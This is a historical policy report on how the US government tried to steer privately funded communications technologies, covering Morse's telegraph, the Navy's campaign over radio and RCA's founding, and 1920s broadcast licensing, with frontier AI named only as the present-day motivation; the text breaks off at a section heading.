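# Government attempts to steer privately financed technologies, from radio to frontier AI

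## What it means to steer a technology, and how to judge failure

Private companies built most of the communications networks in the United States, and the federal government has often wanted something from them that they had no plan to supply. Navy officers wanted long-distance radio. Later officials wanted a say over satellites, encryption (scrambling messages so that outsiders cannot read them), cloud computing and satellite internet. Since 2023 similar disputes have arisen over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a few companies train largely with private money. The government failed in some of these episodes and got part of what it wanted in others.

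To steer a technology is to get it built, sold, used or withheld in a way that its private owners would not have chosen. A government does not steer a technology by buying a product off the shelf or by requiring companies to do what they already do. Any claim that a government steered a technology, or failed to, therefore depends on a guess about what the owners would have done if officials had left them alone.

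### Who pays, who owns, who buys

Private capital dominates a technology when companies pay for most of the research, own the facilities that make or run it, and sell so little to the government that they could carry on without those sales.

Since the 1960s, business has replaced the federal government as the main funder of research and development in the United States. In 1964 the federal government paid for 67% of it and business paid for 31%, according to *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), a brief from NCSES, the federal statistics office for science. In 2024 business paid for 75% and the federal government for about 19%, according to the spending table in the National Science Board's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026).

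It is tempting to read those numbers as a retreat by the state, and that isn't quite right. After inflation, federal research spending nearly doubled over the same sixty years, from $78 billion to $148 billion in 2017 dollars, by the tables in NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. Business spending just grew far faster. What did shrink is the money Washington pays companies to do research: $45 billion in 1964, more than half the federal total, against $28 billion in 2024, about a fifth. That drop probably matters more for steering than the headline shares do, because a firm working on a federal contract has a reason to care what the contract asks for. (Some firms tightened what they count as research in 2023, so comparisons across that year are a little rough.)

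National totals are little guide to any one technology, though, and the balance can shift within a single industry, as it did in computer chips. Glickman, a historian of the tech industry, traces that shift in *AI and Tech Industrial Policy*. Cold War defence needs shaped the early industry, but in the late 1970s civilians began buying vastly more chips than the military did, and chipmakers turned towards the bigger market. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to free itself from the need for mass production but, by its former director's account, couldn't, and it had to rely on civilian firms. Writers at War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, similarly say the Pentagon now has to court the commercial innovation it once drove.

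Glickman argues that government intervention rarely gets the credit it deserves, and that until recently federal agencies supplied most of the money for AI research, filling the gap whenever companies lost patience. The National Science Board figures partly support her, since the federal government still pays for 40% of basic research, more than business does. But paying for the early science does not automatically give a government control over the firm that later sells the product, and the technology may already be in private hands by the time officials want to direct it.

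### The levers

A lever is a means of steering. Seven of them recur:

- Ownership: the state builds or buys the facility and runs it, which leaves no private owner to persuade. It also leaves the state to find the operating money every year.
- Purchasing: the state buys so much, or can so credibly stop buying, that sellers change the product to suit it. A customer with 2% of the market gets polite attention at best.
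- Licensing: nobody may operate without a permit, and officials attach conditions to the permit.
- Export control: a company needs a government licence before an item, or knowledge of it, goes to foreigners. Such a rule can shape what a firm sells at home as well, if the firm would rather make one version than two.
- Secrecy orders: officials forbid an inventor to publish or disclose an invention, typically after seeing it in a patent application.
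- A chosen company: the government helps to create one private firm, or favours it over rivals, so that it serves public aims.
- Subsidy: the state pays for work that companies would not have funded themselves, with or without conditions about what happens afterwards.

Several of these levers work best at a chokepoint, a scarce input or single supplier that everyone who wants the technology depends on. This is partly why writing on the subject, such as Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), usually uses nuclear technology as a contrast, since it depends on physical assets that a state can watch and control. The opposite condition is exit, when customers, firms or allied states move to a supplier or design that the government cannot reach, which can defeat a lever without anyone breaking a rule.

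### Five questions for each case

1. What did officials say they wanted when they acted?
2. Which lever did they use?
3. How did companies and other countries respond?
4. What came of it?
5. What would probably have happened if the government had done nothing?

The first question includes the words "when they acted" because officials who lose tend to remember wanting less. It is also awkward to answer, because a government's agencies, legislature and president often want different things. The fifth question is the hardest, and nobody can answer it with certainty. The best evidence usually comes from other countries, from what private firms had already begun to build, and from rival designs that were close to ready.

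Judging failure also depends on whether officials tried to block a use or direct development. Blocking a use means stopping a technology from being sold, published or used for a particular purpose. Companies only have to abstain, and a government can watch a handful of known firms fairly easily, but a single supplier abroad may be enough to undo the ban. Directing development means getting companies to build something they would otherwise have skipped, or to build it differently. This requires skilled people to work hard on something that was not their idea, and a firm can comply on paper while doing the work badly. A government can succeed at blocking and fail at directing with the same technology in the same year, so a verdict on whether it "controlled" the technology is usually too coarse to be useful.

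A government fails when its attempt leaves it about where it would have been anyway, measured against its stated aim. It partly succeeds when it achieves some of the aim, achieves all of it for a few years, or gets all of it from some companies and none from others. A government can also change its aim, which is not a failure, though it can describe a failure that way. The order of events helps to tell the two apart. If officials changed their minds before companies had put the old aim out of reach, the change was probably real.

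### Morse's telegraph

The American telegraph of the 1840s is a good practice case because it mostly wasn't a government failure, though it looks like a clear one.

In February 1837 the Treasury Secretary, Levi Woodbury, asked for advice on a national telegraph system. Of the 18 replies, 17 assumed an optical system, with people relaying signals by sight, according to Invention & Technology's *The Selling of Samuel Morse*. The other came from Samuel Morse, a painter turned professor, who proposed sending electrical impulses along a wire. Congress gave him $30,000 in 1843 to test the idea, and by May 1844 he had a working line between Washington and Baltimore. In March 1845 Congress put the line under the Postmaster General, Cave Johnson. The Post Office opened it to the public on 1 April, according to USPS's *What hath God wrought?* (2025), and charged a quarter of a cent per character.

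Congress wanted a test of the telegraph and got one. Morse wanted Congress to buy him out and offered his patent rights for $100,000. Johnson, once a fierce sceptic of the telegraph, came to want permanent public control. *Documents in American Telecommunications Policy* (Kittross, 1977) reprints a 1914 Post Office study that includes his annual reports. Johnson wrote that an instrument "so powerful for good or for evil" could not safely stay in private hands beyond the control of law. In 1846 he added that private telegraphs would soon take over much of his department's most important business. He asked Congress to buy the patent or, failing that, to regulate its use.

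Yet Johnson, the official who argued hardest for keeping the telegraph, also undercut his own case. When Morse made his offer, Johnson replied that he doubted any rate of postage could make the line's revenue cover its costs (USPS, *Telegraph*, 2008). He may have been generalising from an unrepresentative line. Washington and Baltimore are 40 miles apart and already had excellent mail, so few people there would pay extra for speed. An extension to New York would probably have done better, but Congress refused to fund one in June 1844 and again in February 1845. Congress had other reasons for caution, since rival inventors disputed Morse's patent and years of litigation lay ahead.

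On 19 June 1846 Congress authorised Johnson to sell the line or lease it to anyone who would run it for its earnings. He sold it on 4 March 1847.

Private promoters were already building, and by the middle of 1846 telegraph lines joined New York to Boston, Buffalo, Philadelphia, Baltimore and Washington. The government still owned the line that had been the country's pioneering public telegraph in April 1845, but it was now one short link among longer private ones. By 1851 the census counted 75 companies and 21,147 miles of wire, according to Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry*. Western Union bought its last two competitors in 1866 and held over 90% of the market.

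The fifth question needs separate answers for the $30,000 grant and the Post Office's wish to keep the line. Without the grant, Americans would probably still have got the electric telegraph, but later. The British promoters William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone already had working telegraphs on several railways, and London investors paid £115,000 for a major stake in their system in 1845. But venture capital was scarce in the United States, and Invention & Technology describes Congress as one of the very few bodies Morse could plausibly sell to. Johnson's campaign to keep the line seems to have changed almost nothing, because private builders went ahead anyway.

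It is harder to say whether a purchase in 1845 would have secured lasting public control. Royal House and Alexander Bain obtained rival telegraph patents in 1846 and 1849, so a government holding Morse's rights would have faced an exit problem, at least until 1852, when the Supreme Court ruled that Bain's device infringed Morse's patent. Britain, which took over its telegraphs in 1870, offers an imperfect comparison. In the 1914 study, the committee calculated that British traffic had grown thirteenfold between 1869 and 1900 and American traffic only eightfold, even though the American population had grown much faster. But the committee was arguing for public ownership, and such ratios depend heavily on the starting year. Western Union's traffic rose nearly elevenfold if one starts in 1867.

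The subsidy worked, in that public money got a technology built sooner than private money would have. The Post Office failed to keep the technology, but the government as a whole never adopted that aim, and no company had to defeat it. Kittross sees this as part of a lasting American habit of handing out seed money "without strings" and then shedding public ownership as soon as possible.

What followed was closer to a real defeat. In 1866 Congress let telegraph companies build along post roads and across public land. In return, government messages got priority at rates set by the Postmaster General, and the United States gained the right to buy any company's lines at an appraised price after five years. For decades, Postmasters General pressed Congress to use that right or build a public system. Reformers in the early 1870s split between a government takeover and a plan by Gardiner Hubbard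 of Boston for a chosen company to carry messages for the Post Office at fixed rates, and this division helped the opponents of both. Western Union's lobbyists blocked almost every bill. Meanwhile the purchase price kept rising, as Postmaster General John Creswell had warned in 1871, because each year of delay added wire that the government would have to pay for. The wires stayed private except for a period of federal control around the First World War.

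### Why a list of failures cannot give a failure rate

This report groups the episodes from radio to frontier AI because the government failed or only partly succeeded in them, so they are a poor guide to how often governments fail. The political science paper *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) is the standard warning about picking cases by their outcome.

Her example was economic growth. Scholars had studied five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico), noticed that all five kept their labour movements under tight control, and concluded that labour repression helps growth. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries on a four-point scale of repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for only about 7% of the variation in growth, and countries with more of it grew slightly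 more slowly. Many slow-growing countries had repressed their unions just as hard as the five successes. Studying only the successes, she wrote, provides half the information needed, and the same is true of studying only the failures. If customers switched to foreign suppliers in every case where a government lost, that proves little until one checks whether they also switched in cases where it won.

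Geddes also found that repression seemed to explain 56% of the variation in growth when she looked at East Asia alone. Nobody had picked those countries for their growth rates, but growth in the region was unusually high, so picking the region had much the same effect. Studying mainly American communications may introduce a similar bias. The committee of 1913 complained that the United States alone among leading nations had left its telegraphs and telephones in private hands. A set of mostly American cases therefore leans towards private control even before anyone selects cases for failure.

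These objections can be partly answered. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, notes that these debates often get stuck on how to define the outcome and which cases make a fair comparison. Both problems apply to "failure". The verdict on the telegraph, for example, depends on whether the government's aim is taken from the Postmaster General's reports or from the votes in Congress. Geddes also accepts that cases chosen by outcome can still explain differences among themselves. They can help show why one government got half of what it wanted and another got nothing, and what companies did in the meantime. Calculating a failure rate would require a sample that also includes the technologies that governments did bring under control.

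## The US Navy's attempt to own long-distance radio, 1899–1921

Postmasters General never persuaded Congress that the government needed its own telegraph, but the Navy had a stronger case for its own radio. On land an officer could nearly always find a telegraph line or a telephone, while a ship beyond the range of flags and lamps had no way to reach anyone except by radio. Early radio was also prone to interference, and two nearby stations transmitting at the same time could wipe out both messages.

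The Navy saw both facts in the autumn of 1899, when it tested equipment belonging to Guglielmo Marconi, the Italian inventor whose British company led the field. According to Howeth (1963), in *Negotiations With the British Marconi Company*, a chapter of his history of Navy radio, two warships exchanged messages up to 36.5 miles apart. But whenever a station on shore transmitted during a message, the receiving tape came out as gibberish. A private station could therefore silence a fleet, by accident or on purpose. (Howeth was a retired Navy captain and mostly takes his old service's side, though he also supplies much of the evidence against it.)

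### Marconi's private network

Before the trials, the Navy had asked to buy two sets, but Marconi's company refused. It offered a lease at £100 a ship each year, provided the Navy fitted at least twenty ships. The Navy went to other makers instead and bought many sets of a German design called Slaby-Arco.

The Marconi company leased radio equipment to ships, and as Howeth explains in *The Origins of Regulation* (1963), its shore stations would not handle messages from ships that did not lease it. Because the company was building stations in all the main maritime countries, a shipowner who chose a rival's set had few people to talk to. New stations made a Marconi lease more attractive, and the income from leases helped to pay for more stations.

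In early 1902 Prince Henry of Prussia, sailing home on the *Deutschland* after a visit to the United States, tried to send President Theodore Roosevelt a message of thanks. The Marconi station at Nantucket refused it because the ship carried Slaby-Arco equipment, and the prince complained to his brother, the Kaiser. Other refusals were more dangerous. Rear Admiral Henry Manney, an American delegate to the later Berlin conference, reported that a Marconi-equipped steamer had refused to help a government vessel find an abandoned ship that was adrift.

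In 1904 Marconi's lawyers told Roosevelt that stations of different design could not communicate efficiently, which was doubtful even then. During the yacht races of 1899 a Navy observer had watched a ship with an American rival's set exchange messages with a Marconi-equipped ship for an hour without difficulty, and by 1906 the Navy was running eight systems side by side. The company had a better argument about money. Its investors had paid for the stations, most of the Marconi companies had run at a loss for almost a decade, and requiring them to exchange messages with other systems would let rivals sell access to a network they had not built. Requiring exchange only for distress calls could have answered this argument, but American officials objected that each operator would then decide for himself what counted as distress.

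### Berlin, and the Senate's delay

The German government called a conference in Berlin in August 1903 to break Marconi's policy. Nine delegations came, according to *Preliminary Conference on Wireless Telegraphy (Berlin, 1903)*, a page from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Seven of them, including the American one, proposed that coastal stations should accept messages from any ship, whatever its equipment. Britain and Italy, which had ties to Marconi, would not agree. Germany had its own interests too, and Howeth concedes in a footnote that its government might well have backed a global monopoly if a German firm had been able to build one.

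The second Berlin conference, in October 1906, drew 27 nations and produced a treaty. Howeth's *Renewed Efforts to Establish Control* (1963) follows the argument day by day. The treaty's key article obliged ships and coastal stations to exchange messages whatever equipment they used. The British delegates could not sign this without breaking their government's contract with Marconi, so the conference allowed a government to exempt named coastal stations if it opened others that served the same region. The Americans then asked for compulsory exchange between ships as well. No other delegation supported them at first, and the chief British delegate promised to fight them "tooth and nail", but the conference adopted the proposal on 31 October as a supplementary agreement.

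American delegates had done as much as anyone to write these rules, but the United States was the last signatory to ratify them. John Griggs led the opposition at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearings in January 1908. He was a former US Attorney General and then president of American Marconi, the British company's subsidiary. He argued that compulsory exchange took the company's property without compensation and reduced the value of its patents. The National Electric Signaling Company, an American firm built on the inventor Reginald Fessenden's patents, opposed the treaty on similar grounds. Republican senators then agreed to leave the treaty in committee while the Navy watched how the companies behaved, and to revive it if the companies refused distress calls.

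The treaty stayed in the Senate committee for four years. In late 1911 the other signatories withdrew their invitation to the United States to attend the next conference, in London. This persuaded senators after years of Navy testimony had failed to. The committee reopened the treaty in February 1912, held a hearing of a few hours and reported it favourably, and the Senate approved it in April.

### From regulating private radio to replacing it

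By early 1904 the Navy, the Army and the Weather Bureau were all building or planning coastal stations, sometimes on the same sites. Roosevelt appointed an interdepartmental board, usually known as the Roosevelt Board, and on 29 July approved its recommendations, under which the Navy would run the government's coastal radio system. The Department of Commerce and Labor would supervise private stations once Congress passed a law, so that no monopoly could control radio.

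The Navy as an institution was not yet asking to own the radio industry. Its General Board of senior admirals had advised Roosevelt that the government should not run all coastal radio and that a military service should not control a business of growing commercial value. Some officers wanted more control. In 1906 interference near Boston forced the Navy to deliver messages to the president's yacht by torpedo boat, and Roosevelt asked Rear Admiral Robley Evans what to do. Evans recommended Navy control of every coastal station. But the Navy's Bureau of Equipment, which handled radio, advised against regulating commercial stations for the time being. It expected one company to dominate before long and thought the Navy could easily make arrangements with it. Howeth finds this position "difficult to understand", and it is hard to reconcile with what the Navy later said about Marconi.

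Congress finally passed a general radio law in 1912. Howeth's *Achievement of Federal Regulation* (1963) sets out its terms:

- Commercial and amateur stations, and their operators, needed federal licences.
- Every station had to give distress calls absolute priority.
- Amateurs had to keep to frequencies above 1,500 kilocycles.
- Naval stations could carry commercial messages where no commercial station lay within 100 miles.
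- In war, "public peril or disaster", the president could close stations or take them over.

A Senate subcommittee had already reported the bill that became the Radio Act of 1912 when the *Titanic* sank on 15 April 1912. The disaster, which many people credit for the law, made its passage certain. The Act succeeded by the standard of the 1904 aims, though it came eight years late and its licensing system collapsed in the 1920s.

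Around 1908, American Marconi had contracts for only 83 of the 188 American commercial ships that carried radio, according to Howeth's *The Early Radio Industry and the United States Navy* (1963). Its largest rival, United Wireless, existed mainly to sell worthless shares. A court convicted its president of fraud in 1910, and in 1912 another court found that the company had infringed Marconi's patents. United Wireless went bankrupt, and British Marconi bought its remaining assets and gave them to American Marconi, which then had a near-monopoly of American commercial radio.

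Howeth blames the stock promoters and an inattentive Congress, but the Navy deserves a share of the blame too. Kruse (2002), in *From Free Privilege to Regulation*, notes that the Navy ignored Fessenden's patent on a radio receiver, bought copies from a cheaper competitor, and encouraged the competitor to carry on even after Fessenden won in court. Fessenden was never paid. His company went into receivership in 1912 for several reasons, but losing its most important potential customer probably made its position worse. Kruse also reports that British Marconi held at least 57% of American Marconi's issued shares in 1905. Navy officials later complained of foreign dominance, but the Navy's own purchasing had weakened one of the few serious American alternatives.

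### The 1917 bill and the wartime purchases

In November 1916 the Commerce Department showed radio companies a draft bill from an interdepartmental committee. It would have let government stations compete for public business, let the Commerce Secretary set private companies' rates, and let the Navy buy any coastal station whose owner wished to sell. Howeth (1963), in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*, reports that Edward Nally, American Marconi's general manager, objected that the government would compete with firms whose prices it controlled, with no such limit on its own. He also objected that the draft offered owners a "reasonable valuation" for their stations without specifying who would decide what was reasonable. Officials could also refuse a licence for new equipment before anyone had built it, which he thought would stifle invention.

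Nally said nothing about a clause limiting foreign shareholding. According to Howeth, Nally did not want to reveal how much of American Marconi foreigners owned. This seems likely, since the company later failed to show the US Shipping Board that Americans held more than half of its shares.

On paper, the Navy could buy stations only from willing sellers. But in a letter of 26 December 1916, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels wrote that the bill aimed to remove commercial companies from ship-to-shore radio, and he asked Congress to go further by buying every commercial station within two years and licensing no more. He argued that private stations caused interference and duplication, and that the government must hold them all before any sign of war. Kruse points out that European navies did not need such a campaign, because their governments already ran the telegraph and telephone and could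 add radio.

The House Merchant Marine Committee opened hearings on the bill in January 1917. Most radio engineers and amateurs sided with Marconi, though the American Radio Relay League, an amateur group, surprised the others by supporting the bill. The United States then broke off relations with Germany, and the committee never sent the bill to the full House. On 7 April, the day after the country entered the war, the Navy took over the operation of all radio stations.

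Operating the stations in wartime did not give the Navy a right to keep them, so Daniels bought what he could. The Navy acquired the stations and patents of the Federal Telegraph Company, a California firm, and then American Marconi's coastal stations. It also persuaded the Shipping Board to buy the radio sets on American ocean-going ships. By the end of 1918 the government owned nearly all the coastal stations in the country, but it held Marconi's high-powered transatlantic stations only temporarily. Even the coastal purchases would do little to give the Navy lasting control unless Congress stopped American Marconi from building new stations after the war.

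Daniels asked the committee for that law on 12 December 1918. He presented his purchases as foresight, but they probably did him more harm than good. George Edmonds, a Pennsylvania Republican, told him that he had used public money to buy up radio "without the consent of Congress" after the committee had declined to approve it. Opponents also repeated their objections from 1917 that a government competitor would drive out private investment and that monopoly would slow invention. An amendment won over many amateurs, but the companies kept opposing the bill, and on 16 January 1919 the committee voted unanimously to shelve it.

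Howeth emphasizes the elections of November 1918, which gave Republicans both houses. The elections explain why Daniels had no prospect of a second chance, but they explain the vote itself less well. The new Congress did not take over until March 1919, and the vote was unanimous, so the bill was also rejected by members of Daniels's own party, who had just heard that the executive branch had bypassed them.

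Daniels tried again in July 1919, asking Congress for a Navy monopoly of both ship-to-shore and transoceanic radio, but Congress did not act. President Wilson had already approved returning the stations to their owners on 1 March 1920. Congress did let naval stations carry private messages in places without adequate commercial service, at first for two years and, from 1927, permanently.

### The Alexanderson alternator

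Most of Daniels's officers had given up on ownership by the spring of 1919 and wanted a strong American company instead. They got their chance because of the Alexanderson alternator, a long-distance radio transmitter.

Marconi's early transmitters used sparks. Each spark produced a burst of radio waves that quickly died away and spread over a wide range of frequencies, which wasted power and caused interference. A continuous wave was steady, stayed within a narrow band and carried further. Ernst Alexanderson, an engineer at General Electric (GE), produced one with a generator. The current from an American power station changes direction and back sixty times a second. Alexanderson's alternator spun fast enough to produce current that did so tens of thousands of times a second, so a large antenna connected directly to the machine gave off a steady radio wave. The machines were big and expensive,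 and they worked only at low frequencies, so they were best suited to sending telegraph messages across oceans.

British Marconi had tried to buy exclusive use of the alternator in 1915, but wartime pressure on British foreign exchange ended the talks. After the armistice it offered $3,048,000 for 24 complete transmitters, or $127,000 each. GE preferred to supply them for a royalty. Marconi then offered another $1 million towards development costs, according to Howeth's *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (1963).

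Commander Stanford Hooper, the Navy's leading radio officer, heard of the talks and warned Daniels. Daniels sent for Rear Admiral William Bullard to run naval communications again. Bullard disliked the idea of a government monopoly and asked for a different post if the job meant supporting one. Daniels told him it did not. Meanwhile Hooper asked GE to wait. On 29 March 1919 Owen Young, the GE executive in charge, described the proposed sale in a letter to Franklin Roosevelt, the acting Navy Secretary. Roosevelt replied on 4 April and asked GE to confer with the Navy before making any final agreement.

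Bullard and Hooper met Young at his New York office on 7 April, without waiting for the conference planned in Washington, and met GE's president and several directors the next day. Bullard argued that the sale would give Britain a monopoly on world communications. The directors replied that no American company could afford the machines and that they owed it to shareholders to recover what GE had spent. At some point Bullard told Young privately that President Wilson himself wanted an American-controlled radio company. The directors voted to end the talks with Marconi.

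It is hard to establish whether Wilson gave such an order. Nobody examined the question until 1929, when both he and Bullard were dead. The best evidence is a story that Wilson, on a drive in Paris, asked his doctor to remind him to send Young a message about American rights in radio. Howeth fills the gaps with what he says "must be assumed". The uncertainty hardly matters to the outcome, because Young believed Wilson had given the order. Howeth mentions no payment and no legal threat from the Navy, only appeals to patriotism and the president's name.

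GE had now spent over $1 million on a machine with no buyer. Within days Young asked Bullard what to do with it, and someone suggested that GE start its own international radio company. Young thought this would fail without a federal charter granting a monopoly, and the Navy officers agreed to help him get one. A draft was ready by 30 May. Under its terms, the Navy would urge Congress to give the company a monopoly of low-frequency radio, the company and the government would share patents, and a senior naval officer would attend board meetings.

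When Daniels returned, he refused to sign. He agreed that the plan had value, but he thought it looked like a monopoly and wanted to consult the Cabinet and Congress. He also repeated that the government ought to own radio, but admitted he doubted he could persuade Congress. So the chosen company never got its charter, though Congress did write a law for a later one, the satellite company Comsat. Young asked Hooper whether a transoceanic company would pay dividends, Hooper said it would, and GE went ahead without the government.

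GE still needed American Marconi's stations and patents. Nally could see that the Navy meant to force his company out and that joining the new one was the best way to avoid this. He and a GE lawyer spent two months in England persuading the parent company to sell. Congress had just refused to pass Daniels's bill, but the British directors feared it might pass another that banned foreign control of American radio stations, and this helped win them over.

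On 5 September 1919 British Marconi sold GE 364,826 shares. GE incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on 17 October, and by late November RCA had taken over American Marconi's business, with Nally as president and Young as chairman. One employee recalled that only the name on the pay cheque had changed. RCA's rules required its directors to be American, limited foreigners to 20% of the voting stock, and allowed the government to take part in the company's affairs as far as the directors thought advisable. Bullard became the government's representative at board meetings.

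### What the Navy got and what GE got

Within about six months of the April meetings, the Navy achieved its aim of taking American international radio out of British hands. But it failed to gain ownership, and it did not get several things its officers had expected from RCA.

They had wanted a company that would license its patents freely. In January 1920 the Navy urged GE and the telephone company AT&T to end a patent deadlock over the vacuum tube, the component that amplified radio signals and could also generate them. The two companies signed an agreement in July 1920. RCA, now the only seller of the tubes to the public, refused to supply them to competing radio operators or to shipowners who did not use RCA's equipment or services. This closely resembled Marconi's old policy, and some of the same managers were running it. In December 1920 Hooper complained to Young, who asked for patience.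 In a January 1921 letter, Hooper wrote that RCA's staff had begun telling the Navy what equipment it could have. RCA also declined to share its patents with the government in exchange for the use of more than 140 government-owned patents. By the end of June 1921 Westinghouse, GE's main rival, had joined the group.

Howeth dates the rapid decline of the Navy's influence over radio policy to Daniels's refusal to back the charter. He may be right, but it isn't clear that a charter would have made RCA follow the Navy's wishes, since the draft promised the company a monopoly and gave the Navy only a representative at its meetings.

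Accounts of the episode differ in emphasis. Howeth's *United States Navy's Contributions to Radio and Communications Industries* (1963) presents the Navy as the main protector of American interests and GE as responding to a patriotic appeal. White's *Big Business and Radio (1915-1922)* also gives the government a large part, saying that it put heavy pressure on American Marconi to sell, but places the sale in a wider pattern of large companies buying their way into radio once it became profitable. Kruse traces commercial rights in radio to what private companies had been doing since before the war, which makes 1919 look like less of a turning point.

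On the evidence in Howeth's own chapters, GE gained more than the Navy. It had spent a million dollars on a machine and was negotiating to sell it to a foreign customer. It ended up with the main American radio company, the high-powered stations, a contract to maintain the radios on 400 ships and an exclusive outlet for its radio products. In return, it had no binding obligation to the Navy. GE doesn't seem to have schemed for this, as Nally's diary records Young saying that GE would rather have stayed out of the radio operating business.

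Howeth has no doubt that the British threat was real, and there were grounds for worry, but control of the alternator would have given Marconi less power over long-distance radio than it seemed. British citizens owned most of American Marconi, British firms dominated the world's undersea cables, and the wartime cutting of Germany's cables had shown Americans the risk of depending on foreign-controlled communications. Exclusive use of the best long-distance transmitter could have extended Marconi's lead. However, the Navy already owned the patents to another continuous-wave transmitter, Federal Telegraph's arc. White explains that short-wave vacuum-tube transmitters also made the alternators obsolete within a couple of years, so RCA built only about a fifth of the alternator capacity it had planned for its showcase station on Long Island. Marconi's company did not act on behalf of the British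 state, either. The British Post Office distrusted it and resisted its 1919 offer to build a radio network for the empire. RCA itself soon joined British Marconi, along with French and German companies, in a consortium for South American traffic.

If the Navy had done nothing, GE would probably have made a deal with Marconi, and a British-controlled company would have carried most American transatlantic radio traffic for some years. American firms would still have held the important vacuum-tube patents and would probably have challenged Marconi once short waves made long-distance radio cheap. The Navy's intervention seems to have decided who owned the network in the 1920s. It had much less effect on how the owners behaved. In late 1921 or early 1922, Young said he knew of no executive department able to speak with authority on radio.

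## Radio broadcasting without an effective licensing law, 1920–1934

When Owen Young complained that no department could speak with authority on radio, the industry was already moving into broadcasting, which he had not planned for. The Navy and GE had wanted RCA to send telegraph messages across oceans. In November 1920 Westinghouse, which had not yet joined the RCA group, began regular programmes from KDKA, a station in Pittsburgh, opening with the results of the presidential election. Westinghouse hoped the programmes would help it sell receiving sets, and anyone with a set could listen for free.

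The United States had three broadcasting stations in September 1921, 28 at the end of that year and 576 at the end of 1922, according to monthly counts reprinted in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett 1990). In 1923, some 249 stations opened and 298 closed. The audience grew more steadily. About 60,000 households had a radio in 1922 and 2.75 million in 1925, according to Census Bureau figures, and the 1930 census found radios in about 12 million homes, or four in ten.

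A newspaper, church or college could set up a small transmitter, and its signal might spoil reception for thousands of listeners. Control of the transatlantic stations, which the Navy had fought for in 1919, did not help prevent this interference.

### Hoover's voluntary system

Herbert Hoover became Commerce Secretary in 1921 and took over the licensing powers in the 1912 Act. The media historian Kirkpatrick notes that the law's drafters had not foreseen how many people would use radio or how they would use it. Hoover wanted broadcasting to grow without interference and the airwaves to stay public. In 1924 he told a congressional hearing that broadcasters should have only temporary permits and that no single group should decide what Americans heard (Moss and Fein, *Radio Regulation Revisited*, 2003).

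Hoover regulated radio mostly through conferences. According to the Radio Service Bulletin's *Report of Department of Commerce Conference on Radio Telephony* (1922), the first, in early 1922, was a small committee led by the director of the Bureau of Standards, and its members included the inventor Edwin Armstrong and officials from the Navy and the Post Office. Three more conferences followed, one a year, and broadcasters came to play a large part in them. At first Hoover's department put every broadcaster on a single wavelength, 360 metres, so stations in the same city had to take turns. Later in 1922 it added a second, 400 metres, for powerful stations that broadcast live performers instead of phonograph records.

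Intercity Radio, a telegraph company, was the first to test Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover's licensing powers in court. It had sent messages between New York and other cities since January 1920. When its licence ran out in November 1921, Hoover refused a new one because he could not find a wavelength that would not cause interference. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923), the D.C. Circuit ordered him to issue it. The court held that the Secretary had to license any applicant who met the statutory conditions, and that he had discretion only in choosing the wavelength likely to cause least interference. The Attorney General had told the department much the same thing in 1912.

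Hoover could not lawfully refuse anyone a license, but he could choose each station's frequency. In the spring of 1923 he spread the broadcasters over about 70 channels. AT&T, RCA and other large companies got the clearer channels, while many educational and religious stations got worse ones. When the channels filled up, Hoover made stations share hours. He then stopped processing new applications, though he had no right to do so under the *Intercity* ruling.

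The established broadcasters tolerated this because it benefited them. They paid nothing for their channels, and the department let anyone who sold a station transfer the licence to the buyer, so channels soon had a market value. In 1924 the *Chicago Tribune* bought a local station for $50,000. When the Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a free licence, the department told it in January 1926 that every channel was taken. Buying a station would have cost the unions $250,000, according to Morris Ernst of the American Civil Liberties Union. At the November 1925 conference the broadcasters asked Hoover to license no more stations, and voted against widening the broadcast band to make room for new ones.

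Hoover kept asking Congress for a proper law, and three bills passed one chamber but never became law. He later blamed his own success, recalling that committee members would say "it is working well, so why bother?" But the system had no way to deal with a broadcaster who disliked his channel and was willing to go to court.

### The Zenith case and the interference of 1926

Zenith, a radio manufacturer, owned a station near Chicago. The station's September 1925 licence allowed it only two hours a week, from ten to midnight on Thursdays, and only when GE's Denver station did not want the time. In December the station moved to 329.5 metres, a wavelength the department had reserved for Canada, and broadcast outside its hours. The government prosecuted the company and its president, E. F. McDonald. McDonald was an industry insider whom the National Association of Broadcasters had named to a committee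 of the Fourth National Radio Conference, held the month before the move, according to the conference's *Proceedings and Recommendations for Regulation of Radio*.

On 16 April 1926, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found for the defendants in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*. Judge Wilkerson reasoned that Congress had written its own list of regulations into the 1912 Act and had given the Secretary no power to add to it. The Act said that a licence should state a station's hours, but he thought this probably referred to a rule about sharing time with nearby naval stations. A broader reading would raise constitutional doubts, because Congress had set no standard for choosing between Zenith and GE. He concluded that a criminal court could not punish conduct that the statute did not clearly forbid.

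The Illinois ruling was one trial judge's narrow reading of a criminal statute, and it did not fit well with the *Intercity* ruling on wavelengths. Hoover could have carried on as before and waited for a higher court, but he asked the Justice Department for its opinion. On 8 July the acting Attorney General, William Donovan, sided with the Illinois judge, and Hoover stopped assigning wavelengths and hours. Hazlett suspects that Hoover let the disorder happen to push Congress into acting. That is possible, since Hoover had wanted a law for years, but after two court defeats and Donovan's opinion he had little left to enforce.

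Stations moved to whatever wavelength they liked, and some raised their power five- or tenfold. About 250 new stations had started broadcasting by the spring of 1927, bringing the total to 732 on 89 wavelengths, according to a regulator's speech reprinted by the Federal Radio Commission (1927). Of these, 41 were on or overlapping the six channels reserved for Canada, and 129 were between regular channels.

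Each station transmits on a steady carrier wave. When two carriers of slightly different frequency reach the same receiver, it produces a whistle whose pitch is the difference between them, so stations 2 kilocycles apart make a tone of 2,000 cycles a second. Orestes Caldwell, one of the new regulators, said a listener might think he had bought "a peanut roaster with assorted whistles". To avoid these whistles, engineers wanted at least 10 kilocycles between channels. A station in the middle of a gap spoiled its own signal and those on either side.

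### The Radio Act and the reallocation of 1928

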